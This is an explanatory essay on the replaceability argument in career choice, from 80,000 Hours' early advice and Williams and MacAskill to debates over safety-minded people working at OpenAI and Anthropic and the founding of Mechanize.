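# The replaceability argument for AI capabilities work, from 80,000 Hours to Mechanize

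## What is the replaceability argument, and why did 80,000 Hours retreat from it?

The replaceability argument holds that taking a job changes the world less than the work done in it would suggest, because an employer who loses one candidate usually hires another. People use it to play down both the good they would do in an admired profession and the harm they would do in a disreputable one. In recent years, people have used it to defend work to make AI systems more capable, as distinct from work to make them safer, both at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and at the startup Mechanize.

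The argument became popular through effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find and take the actions that do the most good, using evidence and reasoning. Much of the movement's career advice comes from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that takes its name from the rough length of a working life. Its founder, Benjamin Todd, gave the standard illustration in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, a post of July 2015. Someone becomes a surgeon and performs 100 life-saving operations. Her direct impact, the good she visibly does in the job, is 100 lives. Had she chosen another career, though, the hospital would probably have found another surgeon, who would have saved many of the same patients. Her counterfactual impact is what remains after subtracting that:

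counterfactual impact = the outcome with you − the outcome without you

If the other surgeon would have saved 90 of the 100, she adds ten lives.

The same subtraction works for harm. Suppose you would do 100 units of harm a year in a job. If the employer's next choice would do just as much, the difference is −100 − (−100) = 0, and taking the job makes nothing worse. If the next choice would do only half as much, the difference is −100 − (−50) = −50, so taking the job still adds 50 units of harm a year, half the original figure.

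The harm a worker adds by taking a job is close to zero only if a replacement is almost certain to be found and almost certain to do equal damage. If p is the chance that the employer fills the post anyway, and r is the replacement's harm as a share of the worker's, then the worker adds 1 − pr of the harm they do in the job. With an 80% chance of a replacement who does 90% as much harm, that share is 28%. If the job does enormous harm, even 5% of it could outweigh any good the salary might buy.

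### What complicates the sum

Sometimes the employer would not have hired anyone else instead. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, gave the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that effective altruists favoured as an employer. He said that Jane Street has no hiring quota and takes every qualified person it can find, so someone who accepts an offer there does not displace another candidate. Kuhn called this threshold hiring. Todd took up the idea in a 2020 podcast with his colleague Arden Koehler, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*. He pointed out that a startup with 50 staff and room for 1,000 may need many years to reach the size at which one hire displaces another, and that few people stay in a job that long.

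Even when there is a runner-up, they may be much worse than the top candidate. Job-seekers tend to assume that when hundreds of people apply, the second choice is sure to be nearly as good as the first. Rob Wiblin tested this in 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019), using a spreadsheet to generate random pools of imaginary applicants. When ability followed a bell curve, as height roughly does, the assumption held. The gap between the best two applicants shrank as the pool grew, and levelled out at around 0.3 standard deviations. When ability followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of exceptional people, the gap widened as the pool grew, because a bigger pool is more likely to include someone exceptional, so stiffer competition would make the winner harder to replace.

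Wiblin did not know which curve fits real jobs, and the answer depends on it. The effect is also smaller when an employer hires many people: in his lognormal pool, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was a twentieth of the gap between the top two. Being the best applicant counts against taking a harmful job in any case, since, as Koehler remarked to Todd, you might be better at causing harm than the next person.

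Taking a job also affects what the runner-up does next. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a post on the EA Forum, gives the example of a software developer who accepts a job at Charity A. The runner-up goes to Charity B, which would otherwise have hired someone weaker, and that weaker candidate goes to Charity C, where the alternative was barely qualified. The developer's decision has improved all three organisations. Harmful industries can see similar effects. When someone takes a tobacco job, the industry gains a worker if the runner-up takes another tobacco job, but not if he becomes a teacher instead.

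In 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan used labour economics to work out how many workers an industry gains on average when one more person joins it. An extra person willing to do a kind of work pushes its wage down very slightly. At the lower wage, employers want a few more staff and some workers leave for other trades, so the newcomer partly fills a new job and partly replaces someone who leaves. The average gain is always between zero and one worker. It depends on the elasticities of demand and supply, which measure how strongly employers and workers respond to a change in the wage. If a small fall in pay leads employers to create three jobs for every worker who leaves, each newcomer adds 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75 of a job. If the two responses are equal, each newcomer adds 0.5 of a job.

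One graduate's application doesn't change wages across an industry. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan replies that most newcomers change nothing, but a few lead an employer to hire when it otherwise wouldn't have. On this view, if 1,000 extra workers would have an effect, each has a thousandth of it in expectation.

The post offers rough figures by industry:

- Professions with a fixed number of places, such as barristers in the UK, gain close to zero jobs from one more entrant.
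- Banking and consultancy gain less than 0.5, because people with transferable skills leave easily when pay slips.
- Charities gain perhaps 0.5 to 1, because people who badly want charity work stay put.
- Very specialised employers gain close to 1.

These are informed guesses. Economists have few estimates for single occupations, and those O'Keeffe-O'Donovan found for how nurses respond to a hospital's pay ranged from 0.1 to 3.8. The model also assumes that all workers are equally skilled, and it counts jobs, which are only a stand-in for the good or harm an industry does. Still, banking, the industry early users of the argument had in mind, falls on the more replaceable side of the scale.

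There are at least four ways to count the impact of a career. The naive way credits a person with everything she does. The second, the single comparison, subtracts what the runner-up would have done in her place. The third, borrowed from baseball statistics, subtracts what a barely employable worker would have done, on the theory that someone moves up to fill each vacancy until a new person enters at the bottom. The fourth compares the whole world with her in the job to the whole world without her in it. This gives the right answer, but nobody can work it out in practice.

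One member of the movement compared the four methods by simulating four scenarios 10,000 times each, to see which of two fields each would recommend to a randomly chosen worker. Single comparison failed badly when one field had a tenth of the people and jobs of the other. It favoured the larger field only 26% of the time, while the whole-world count favoured it 49% of the time. In a small field the next-best person tends to be much less able, and single comparison ignores everyone further along the chain. The naive count overrated a field full of talented people, choosing it 70% of the time when 62% was correct. Subtracting the barely employable worker gave results within about four percentage points of the correct figure in every scenario.

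The simulation assumed a fixed number of jobs and filled every vacancy with the next person in line, so we can learn little from it about industries where jobs stay empty or wages change. Its author gave only a 15% chance that the baseball method would noticeably improve anyone's choices. If the method is right, though, a talented person who compares herself only with an equally talented runner-up will underestimate her effect, whether good or bad.

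### From George to the bankers

Philosophers had argued over the same reasoning decades earlier. In *A critique of utilitarianism*, his contribution to a 1973 book with J. J. C. Smart, Bernard Williams described George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory researching chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on if he refuses, and that the next candidate would pursue the research more zealously.

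The formula implies that George should accept the job. If he would do 100 units of harm and the zealot 150, taking the job prevents 50. Williams did not dispute the arithmetic, but he thought the conclusion was wrong because each of us has a special responsibility for what we ourselves do, and because a theory that requires George to set aside his deepest convictions whenever doing so gives a better total outcome is an attack on his integrity.

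Forty years later William MacAskill, then a philosopher at Oxford, applied the subtraction to career choice. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), he imagined a graduate, Sophie, who can either work as a charity doctor in the developing world or take a job that pays $150,000 a year and give away two-thirds of it. As a doctor she might save ten lives a week, but her replacement would save nine. As a donor she is nearly irreplaceable, because whoever took the high-paying job in her place would give little to charity. Effective altruists call this second option earning to give.

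MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good by earning to give as by working for a charity. Her donations would pay for two charity workers, at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and half of the good she would have done there would have happened anyway. Replaceability is only the last factor in 2 × 10 × 2, so without it the estimate would still be 20 times as much good.

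The second half of the paper relies heavily on the replaceability argument. In it, MacAskill defended what he called the Strong Claim, that it is often better to earn to give in a morally controversial career than in a blameless one that pays less. If Sophie turns down an engineering job at a petrochemical company, another engineer will take it, probably one who cares less about the climate. If she takes the job and causes no more carbon dioxide emissions than the other engineer would have, her choice leaves nobody worse off and benefits the people who receive her donations.

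That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. A company that hires the best applicant may well extract more oil than it would have with the runner-up, and if her arrival adds even a fraction of an engineer to the industry, emissions probably rise. MacAskill acknowledged in a footnote that replacement could be considerably more complex than in his example, but he thought the basic philosophical point still held. It does hold for Sophie the doctor, but if Sophie the engineer adds any labour to the industry, it is no longer true that nobody is worse off. She then has to rely on his other defence, that a person may cause harm she foresees but does not intend if the good she does is great enough.

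MacAskill also replied to Williams that many graduates have no deep commitment against oil or finance, so such a job does not violate their integrity. And a climate campaigner who refuses the petrochemical job, he argued, may have misunderstood what her own commitment requires if her donations would do more for the climate than her refusal. He pointed to Friedrich Engels, who worked at a capitalist firm, and hated it, in order to fund Karl Marx, and to Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and spent the proceeds on saving 1,200 Jews. But as MacAskill stressed, Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than his replacement would have. Few people who take a controversial job plan to do that, so Schindler is a poor model for the ordinary employee.

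80,000 Hours gave would-be bankers a simpler version of the argument. Its early post *The replaceability effect* asked whether becoming a banker would be bad if banking itself were pretty bad. Kuhn described the answer that had become a core idea of effective altruism, which was that an unethical job is fine because someone else will take it if you don't.

### The 2015 retreat

In a July 2015 post, Todd tried to take that answer back. In most circumstances, he disagreed with people who ignored the harm of a job because someone else would do it, and with people who dismissed a job at a good charity for the same reason. The argument shows only that counterfactual impact is smaller than direct impact, not how much smaller, and "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm."

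He then listed 80,000 Hours' mistakes. It had sometimes presented a misleadingly simple view, in which a person need only compare herself with whoever would have taken the job instead. It had suggested that direct impact typically counts for almost nothing. It had used the argument as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs, and had been slow to speak up once it knew that people were misusing it. Todd apologised for this on behalf of the group. He singled out the damage to charities, fearing that the argument had put people off high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours. He did not mention anyone who had taken a harmful job because of it.

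Todd (2012), in his master's thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, had already criticised the comparison with a single replacement, which he called the Simple Analysis, because in reality one replacement sets off a chain of others. By his account, people were wrongly counting only their direct impact, but the full correction was hard to spell out, so the group had chosen between a cruder idea that was sometimes more accurate and a better one that sometimes misled. By 2015 he thought it might have been wiser not to draw attention to replaceability.

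He kept the formula, and he still counted replaceability as a reason to earn to give, though now a relatively weak one. He dropped the assumption that the formula's result is usually near zero. Anyone claiming this about a particular job would have to investigate it, for instance by asking the employer what it would do if it could not hire them. Everyone else would do better to ask whether the organisation does valuable work and whether they would be good at the job.

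Related advice changed in the same direction. That same month 80,000 Hours announced that only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term. MacAskill had used "often" in his Strong Claim, but in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (2017) he concluded that people should almost never choose work that does serious harm directly, even if the good it makes possible looks larger.

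When Todd discussed the subject again with Koehler in 2020, he guessed that wage effects cut a person's impact by about half on average. She said this sounded suspiciously convenient. His larger point was that a 50% correction is small compared with the other uncertainties in choosing a career, and that uncertainty about the correction is a reason not to rely on it. He still holds the original insight, and said on the podcast EconTalk in May 2026 that a doctor has less impact than you might think.

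### Harm that would happen anyway

Todd's 2015 post also raised an objection that holds even if an identical replacement is certain and the counterfactual harm is therefore zero. Todd wrote that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim just beforehand. Most theories that reject consequentialism, the view that outcomes alone make acts right or wrong, forbid harming a person even if somebody else is about to do it.

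A consequentialist can answer that the victim dies either way, and that a rule against pulling the trigger oneself can lead to other people's deaths. In the best example, which is Williams's own, soldiers are about to kill twenty captives, and their captain offers to spare nineteen if a traveller, Jim, will shoot one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim, and MacAskill emphasized that concession. But Jim's shot saves nineteen people, while shooting the hitman's victim a moment early saves nobody. Perfect replaceability can at most cancel the harm of a job, so a person who relies on it still needs some separate good, such as Sophie's donations, to make the job worth taking.

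MacAskill thought consequentialist reasons were enough to rule out "reprehensible" careers, such as hitman or concentration camp guard, however large the donations. He argued that a morally sensitive person could hardly bring herself to do such work, and that doing it would risk discrediting philanthropy. Todd applied similar reasoning to harmful jobs in general. He argued that doing harm may damage a person's character and reputation, or encourage others to do the same, even if someone else would otherwise have done exactly the same work.

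Williams was suspicious of such additions. He observed that people accept very thin evidence for remote effects when those effects support the respectable answer, and he doubted that George was prominent enough for his example to matter. That seems fair for one obscure chemist, but less fair where applicants know one another and watch what the others do. If ten people are qualified for a harmful post, each can truthfully say that one of the other nine would take it, but the post stays empty if all ten refuse. The effect of one refusal then depends on how many of the other nine it persuades to refuse.

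## Does the argument justify safety-minded people joining OpenAI or Anthropic?

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, employ many people who think AI could cause a catastrophe. Some of them defend their jobs as the bankers did, by saying that another engineer would make the models more capable if they didn't. Others say the world is better off with them in the job than with whoever would have taken it instead. They do much the same capabilities work as that person would, but they also argue for caution inside the company, pick up skills they can later use in safety research, or donate part of a large salary.

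These two defences are hard to combine, because a person who is better than her replacement can't be fully replaceable. Suppose her job would do 100 units of harm and 60 of good and, as in the earlier example, there is an 80% chance that someone else would take it and do 90% as much harm. She then adds 28 units of harm by accepting. If the replacement would also do 90% as much good, she adds about 17 units of good and should turn the job down. She should also turn it down if nobody would replace her, because replaceability reduces the good and the harm she adds in the same proportion. But if the replacement would do only a quarter as much good, she adds 48 units of good and should accept.

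If a safety-minded engineer relies on the replaceability argument, the good she does has to be harder to replace than the harm. That is easy to believe if she gives away half her salary, since few other applicants would. It is harder to believe if she joins a safety team, because the runner-up for the job probably worries about AI too, although the runner-up may do safety work elsewhere if she takes the job.

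### 80,000 Hours' advice

80,000 Hours first reviewed these jobs in June 2023. Before a later rewrite, its review *Should you work at a leading AI company?* called them an important option whose impact was complex to assess. 80,000 Hours thought many roles had high potential to reduce risk, and it counted the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance and security as an advantage.

The organisation had also asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a role that advances capabilities. Eleven replied, and its *Anonymous advice* gives their answers in full. Those in favour mostly argued that one person's contribution to capabilities is small, rather than that someone else would make it. One pointed out that around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add 1/6,000 to the field.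 If progress rose in line with headcount, that researcher would speed up the field by about an hour and a half a year. The respondent thought that what the researcher could learn and the influence they could gain would matter much more, but added that the argument doesn't cover large labs or funders.

Another respondent thought that talent in AI is extremely concentrated and that the top researchers single-handedly contribute a large part of total progress. If so, 1/6,000 is far too low for the people a frontier lab most wants to hire.

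Others disagreed about what an insider could achieve. One thought the harm of hastening AI before anyone knows how to control it outweighs any influence gained from within, and that conscientious people who join weaken the message sent by those who refuse. A more sympathetic respondent thought people could take capabilities roles to learn skills, but that lobbying from inside justified only very senior ones. The same respondent warned that people who join a lab may make friends there and come to believe the risks are overblown, without hearing any argument that would have convinced them before they joined. Someone who changes in this way may do no more good than the runner-up would have, which removes the case for hiring them instead.

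80,000 Hours rewrote the review in August 2024 as *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, and has not substantially updated it since. Announcing the new version, Koehler (2024) said that events since the original had made the organisation more concerned about work at these companies. Its recommendation is now "it's complicated". It sees high potential in "some" roles, where it previously said "many", and says that influencing a lab's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. It still recommends certain jobs in safety research, governance and information security. It advises readers to avoid most other roles, including marketing, fundraising, operations and research on more powerful models, unless they trust the lab's leadership enough to want the whole company to succeed.

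80,000 Hours also answers applicants who say that someone else would do the work anyway. It argues that a job offer is a reason to think you would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the labs are short of talent, so an extra candidate probably means more work gets done. And if you believe the work is harmful, you have a strong common-sense reason not to do it yourself, even if it will happen regardless.

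The point about hiring matters most for replaceability. Like Jane Street, a lab that would gladly employ both candidates loses a worker when one declines. 80,000 Hours infers the shortage of workers from pay and hiring speed, not from a count of unfilled posts, but the inference is reasonable. The shortage also strengthens the case for some safety jobs, which 80,000 Hours describes as very hard to fill.

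### The dispute over OpenAI's job listings

80,000 Hours also runs a job board, and on 3 July 2024 EA Forum member Raemon (2024) asked it to stop advertising OpenAI's vacancies, giving several reasons in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, but gave it nowhere near that much and then disbanded it. OpenAI had also used agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising it, and several former employees had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly.

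Raemon accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI. But they would need an unusual ability to keep their own judgement inside the company, and a job board can't select for that.

Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied the same day. He too had lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first, but he didn't regard a listing as an endorsement. As recently as February, 80,000 Hours had defended listing some non-safety roles at the labs on the grounds that a job there could be the best career step for some readers. Barnes said the board now listed only information-security and direct safety roles at OpenAI. He argued that even a reckless company should keep its models from leaking to competitors, so people who guard them do good work. He thought safety researchers could also do good work, even if they had little power and their work came second to capabilities.

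His argument is strongest for security, because security staff don't need to change anyone's mind at the company. It is weaker for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, because the label can cover many kinds of job. Raemon guessed, with 60% confidence, that one advertised alignment post was really a capabilities job with some lip service to safety, and asked how 80,000 Hours would know if OpenAI were mislabelling such roles. Barnes didn't expect the team descriptions to be outright lies, but said he would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year.

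Another commenter asked what difference the listing itself made. OpenAI is the best-known AI company, so anyone who learns of its vacancies only from 80,000 Hours is unlikely to contribute much to safety there. A listing might persuade someone who was hesitating, but mainly by suggesting that 80,000 Hours approves. The organisation reworded its disclaimers and said it would look for ways to avoid implying endorsement. Those changes address the appearance of approval, but they don't show that the board reaches good researchers who would otherwise have missed the job.

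### Christiano and RLHF

Alignment research had already improved OpenAI's products once. From 2017 until the start of 2021, Paul Christiano worked there on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Christiano wanted a basic alignment method that researchers could study and improve. OpenAI later used RLHF in ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch in late 2022.

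In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF. In a footnote added later, he made what he called a wild guess about how much this work and his work on early language models had sped up AI. He thought he was probably among the 100 people who had accelerated AI the most, but not among the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

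His estimate is so low partly because he thought RLHF was replaceable. He argued that developers could get nearly the same results by training a model to imitate good answers, and that the more RLHF mattered commercially, the more certain it became that somebody would develop it. He also expected that if progress were slowed, it would partly catch up later as people discovered what existing models could do.

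Christiano argued that RLHF was still worth developing because of the timing. He developed it before it had much commercial value, so alignment researchers could start earlier on the harder problems, and companies would have adopted it later anyway. If he was right, the harm from his work was more likely than the good to have happened without him.

One commenter on Christiano's essay thought he had badly underestimated the harm. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT alone had advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment, and that most of its success came from RLHF. Christiano instead credited the convenient chat interface and a better underlying model. He called replaceability "a huge correction term" and preferred to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. After some discussion, he guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful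 AI by one to four weeks, while the commenter guessed eight to sixteen. Both estimates cover the whole release, so RLHF's share must be smaller, and both depend on guesses about how investment affects progress.

They also disagreed about who would have replaced Christiano. Christiano named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. He thought Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good. The commenter replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted he would have. But if your most likely replacement shares your worries, the right comparison is with a world where you both hold back.

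The AI company Conjecture replied to Christiano's essay three weeks later with *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It argued that an idea that seems obvious to one researcher could go unused for years, because few people worked at the cutting edge and, before ChatGPT, they faced little market pressure. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in steps. A small circle of hobbyists and developers around the game AI Dungeon knew about it for a few years before it spread. This is good evidence that "someone would have done it" can mean years later, though it doesn't show how long RLHF would have been delayed.

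Conjecture also argued that small early gains have large effects later because progress is exponential for a time, but exponential growth alone doesn't imply this. If capabilities double every year, a 1% gain today brings every later milestone forward by about five days, whether it is one year away or ten. The head start grows only if the early gain also speeds up later growth, such as by attracting investors. ChatGPT did attract investors, which is why the size of its effect matters so much to this dispute.

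Michael Nielsen, of the Astera Institute, made a more general objection in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He argued that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities, and that developers can easily reuse the techniques to build less safe models. 80,000 Hours accepts that alignment can speed up AI, since systems are more useful when they do what people want, but guesses that a lot of this research still reduces risk on balance. Where Nielsen is right, safety researchers can't avoid the harm by avoiding capabilities work, because their safety research also advances capabilities.

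### A careful lab at the frontier

Christiano thought the better argument against people like him was that safety-minded researchers had helped to train language models at all. Anthropic trains them as a business. Seven people left OpenAI to start it in 2021, after disagreements related to safety. People usually defend such a company by applying replaceability to a whole lab. They argue that AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, is coming anyway, so careful people should be at the front.

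Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), 80,000 Hours' largest funder. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2023) proposed a successful, careful AI lab as one of four main ways to reduce the danger from AI, but he had serious reservations. He wrote that a lab can do almost unlimited harm, and that until its systems are dangerous, it can nearly always argue that it must move fast and raise money now to do good later.

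Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president and owns shares in it, so he is not a neutral source. He defended the company that July in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said too many labs don't believe in the risks or don't care, and he rejected the common view that all labs would like to slow down but are afraid to do so alone. If Anthropic withdrew, he argued, its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and of recruiting people who want to work at the frontier.

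When the interviewer asked whether the others would slow down at all, Karnofsky said AI progress would slow, since some people now working on capabilities would stop. So he doesn't think Anthropic is fully replaceable. His case depends on good he believes only a competitive lab can do, such as developing safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, or gathering evidence about the most advanced models. In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, setting out how it would handle the risks of more powerful models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar frameworks within a year. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced them. This is some evidence that rivals will copy a safety policy, though a company can adopt one without becoming much safer.

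Conjecture had warned against arguments of this kind two years earlier. It argued that people can gain money and prestige by finding reasons to advance capabilities, and that a single group can act on its reasons without the others' agreement. It concluded that the benefits to alignment should be overwhelmingly clear before anyone advances capabilities.

In the comments on Karnofsky's playbook, a reader made a similar objection about Anthropic. The reader distrusted the claim that others would have done a bad thing anyway, because it assumes too much certainty about what would have happened. An additional serious competitor can attract investors and show that competition is possible, and in 2023 there were hardly any other companies near the frontier. The reader guessed that Anthropic's existence had led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner and, over nine months, had brought advanced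 AI forward by three to five months.

Karnofsky objected that releasing a product a few months early doesn't bring advanced AI forward by the same amount. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its research would have continued, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out. The reader thought that holding a product back could delay advanced AI by even longer than the gap between release dates, because early products bring in money and talent that speed up later work. Karnofsky's argument seems stronger, at least for ChatGPT, because waiting a few months would have postponed much of the investment rather than prevented it.

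But he also said that in mid-2022 he had worried about this kind of acceleration. By 2023 he had become less negative about careful labs, because ChatGPT was already out and further acceleration would matter less. His defence of a careful lab therefore depends on when the lab starts competing.

### One person or the whole group

Each safety-minded engineer may be replaceable even if the group is not. Christiano guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. A hundred people who each did the same would have sped it up by tens of percent if their contributions added up. They probably don't, since researchers often duplicate one another's work. But duplication can also hide the size of the group's effect. If two people would each have made the same discovery, neither makes a difference alone, though together they might.

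Safety-minded people at these companies are closely connected. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, managed Christiano at OpenAI and persuaded him to train models on real human feedback straight away instead of starting with simulated feedback. An engineer who says that someone else would have taken her job may well be thinking of a friend who shares her worries.

Two participants in an online discussion disagreed about how much AI progress this community accounts for. One argued that it did a fairly small share of all capabilities work, but a much larger share of the work by people who took AGI seriously when most researchers didn't, and so helped to create the labs. The other replied that founding the labs should itself count as capabilities work, which would make the community responsible for a very significant fraction of the past decade's total. The answer depends heavily on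 how much credit founders should get for a lab's later output, and neither participant offered a calculation.

A third commenter doubted that the acceleration had been large enough for the world to have lost much useful time. The commenter argued that anyone who blames the community for the labs should also credit it with the wider movement to prevent catastrophes, without which the world would face the same risks less prepared. That is a fair point about the overall balance, but it implies that others would not have done the good the community did, which makes it hard to excuse the harm by saying that others would have done it anyway.

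In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky also considered what would happen if everyone who shares his view of the danger stayed away from AI companies and capabilities work. He expected only a slight slowdown, because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent, and he thought the result would be worse overall. This answers the group objection better than arguing that another applicant would take the job. But it is only a forecast about 2025, when many other people wanted to build AGI, and it doesn't show that the group was replaceable when its members were helping to found the labs.

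The person who wanted to count the founding of the labs disagreed with him even about the present. This participant argued that many researchers now talk about AGI because it has become respectable, while people who think independently about advanced AI still work out what to build next. Anthropic took seriously the idea that AI could improve itself, which helped it catch up with OpenAI and DeepMind from far behind. If this is right, the people hardest to replace in safety work may be hard to replace in capabilities work for the same reason.

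## How was the argument applied to Mechanize, and how did critics answer?

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, announced the company in April 2025 after working together at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. They said they wanted to make the full automation of the economy possible as soon as they could, and did not present Mechanize as a careful competitor. They estimated that workers earn around $60 trillion a year worldwide, and called the potential market "absurdly large". Their investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *You Better Mechanize*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), collected the announcement and the first reactions.

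Mechanize planned to make RL environments its main product. These are simulated tasks with an automatic grader, which developers use to train models by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards success. In a simple one, a model might have to change some code and be rewarded if the result passes a set of tests. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) expected developers to train models on data from professionals at work before using the environments, so that the models would succeed often enough to earn some rewards.

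Existing environments were crude, and tests can't easily show whether code will be hard to maintain or whether it does what a customer wanted when the request was vague. The founders thought a shortage of realistic environments would soon severely hold back AI. Their immediate goal was to "remove this bottleneck and accelerate progress toward a fully automated economy."

### Why people who knew Epoch objected

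Open Philanthropy was Epoch's largest funder and also funded 80,000 Hours. Epoch raised funds and advertised jobs on the EA Forum. People who feared a catastrophe relied on its research in their forecasts, and many of them assumed its staff shared their worries.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor, as Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. On the EA Forum, one commenter asked whether Epoch should return or redistribute any unspent donations made before its views changed. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained more generally that safety researchers were good at finding sources of power over AI, such as tests for its most worrying capabilities, and that this consistently led people to use those sources to speed AI up.

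Besiroglu told Ngo that the founders had never been part of the AI safety community. Ngo accepted that this made them a less central example, but thought his point still held because they had benefited enough from the community. Tao Lin, who had talked to all three founders over several years, remembered them discussing safety in good faith without ever sounding opposed to acceleration, and he did not feel betrayed. Oliver Habryka disagreed and said the founders had clearly communicated safety priorities, but the words he quoted came from Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, who was not leaving Epoch.

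Sevilla had said that he took AI risks seriously, but he had since grown more sceptical of them and now supported faster development on balance. He wrote that explosive growth in ten years instead of twenty might make a big difference to the health of his older relatives. He would not wait a century even to cut the chance that AI is bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because almost everyone he knows would be dead by then. He stressed that these were his own views and that Epoch's staff held a range of them. Donors who expected Epoch to favour caution had some reason to feel let down, but by Epoch more than by the three people who left.

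Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, objected to the company on other grounds. He pointed out that automating most human labour is so valuable that many of the world's biggest companies were already trying to do it. The replaceability argument usually starts from this premise, but it did not reassure Aguirre, who saw Mechanize as one more entrant in a race he expected to end badly for most people.

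### The inevitability claim

The founders gave their fullest public defence that October in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compared humanity to a stream running down into a valley, arguing that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever barriers are put in the way. On this view, nobody can save human jobs by building AI tools that assist workers instead of agents that replace them. They argued that competition will favour robots because a thousand of them can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present, while a cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time.

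This is an inevitability claim, the claim that the technology will arrive sooner or later whatever any one actor does. The replaceability argument concerns what happens if one particular person or company stays out. Inevitability doesn't establish replaceability, since a technology may be certain to arrive even if one company brings it forward by ten years.

Simultaneous inventions give some support to both. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876, so the world would probably have had a telephone almost as soon without Bell.

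But famous coincidences are a poor guide to how long a typical invention would have been delayed, and Conjecture's example of chain-of-thought prompting, which took a few years to spread, suggests that delays can last years. Even in their own AI example, the founders estimated that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. That is quick by historical standards, but far longer than the days or months people usually argue about when estimating the effect of one researcher or lab.

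The founders also pointed to civilisations that separately developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their society and his had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, monumental stone buildings and professional armies. The founders concluded that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* replied with examples of technologies that people invented and then neglected. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but not on carts. In the second century BC, the Greeks built a mechanical computer to track the heavens, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. The title likens the founders' view to John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. Drago has a stake in the debate, since his company, Workshop Labs,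 builds AI meant to keep people economically useful.

Drago's examples are stronger evidence against replaceability than against inevitability. The founders could answer that wheels and clockwork were widely adopted eventually. Drago foresaw this reply and objected that a theory can never be proved wrong if its defenders can always ask for more time. But replaceability depends on somebody else doing the same work soon, and that isn't safe to assume if a society can go for centuries without making serious use of something its children play with.

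Mechanize's founders accepted that regulation has restrained nuclear power, but thought this was easy because coal and gas do the same job. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. One reader on the forum LessWrong replied that the world has fewer nuclear weapons than at the height of the Cold War, and that countries have refrained from using them. That shows people can limit a powerful technology, though the countries with the largest arsenals have not given up their nuclear weapons.

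Drago's best example is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for it long before it could compete with fossil fuels, and now it can. This shows that people can change which technology wins when there is a possible substitute, and the founders had already allowed for substitutes. The remaining disagreement is whether AI that assists workers could ever compete with AI that replaces them. Drago thinks it might, because tools for individuals have more potential customers and their makers can improve them faster, but he admits he can't guarantee it.

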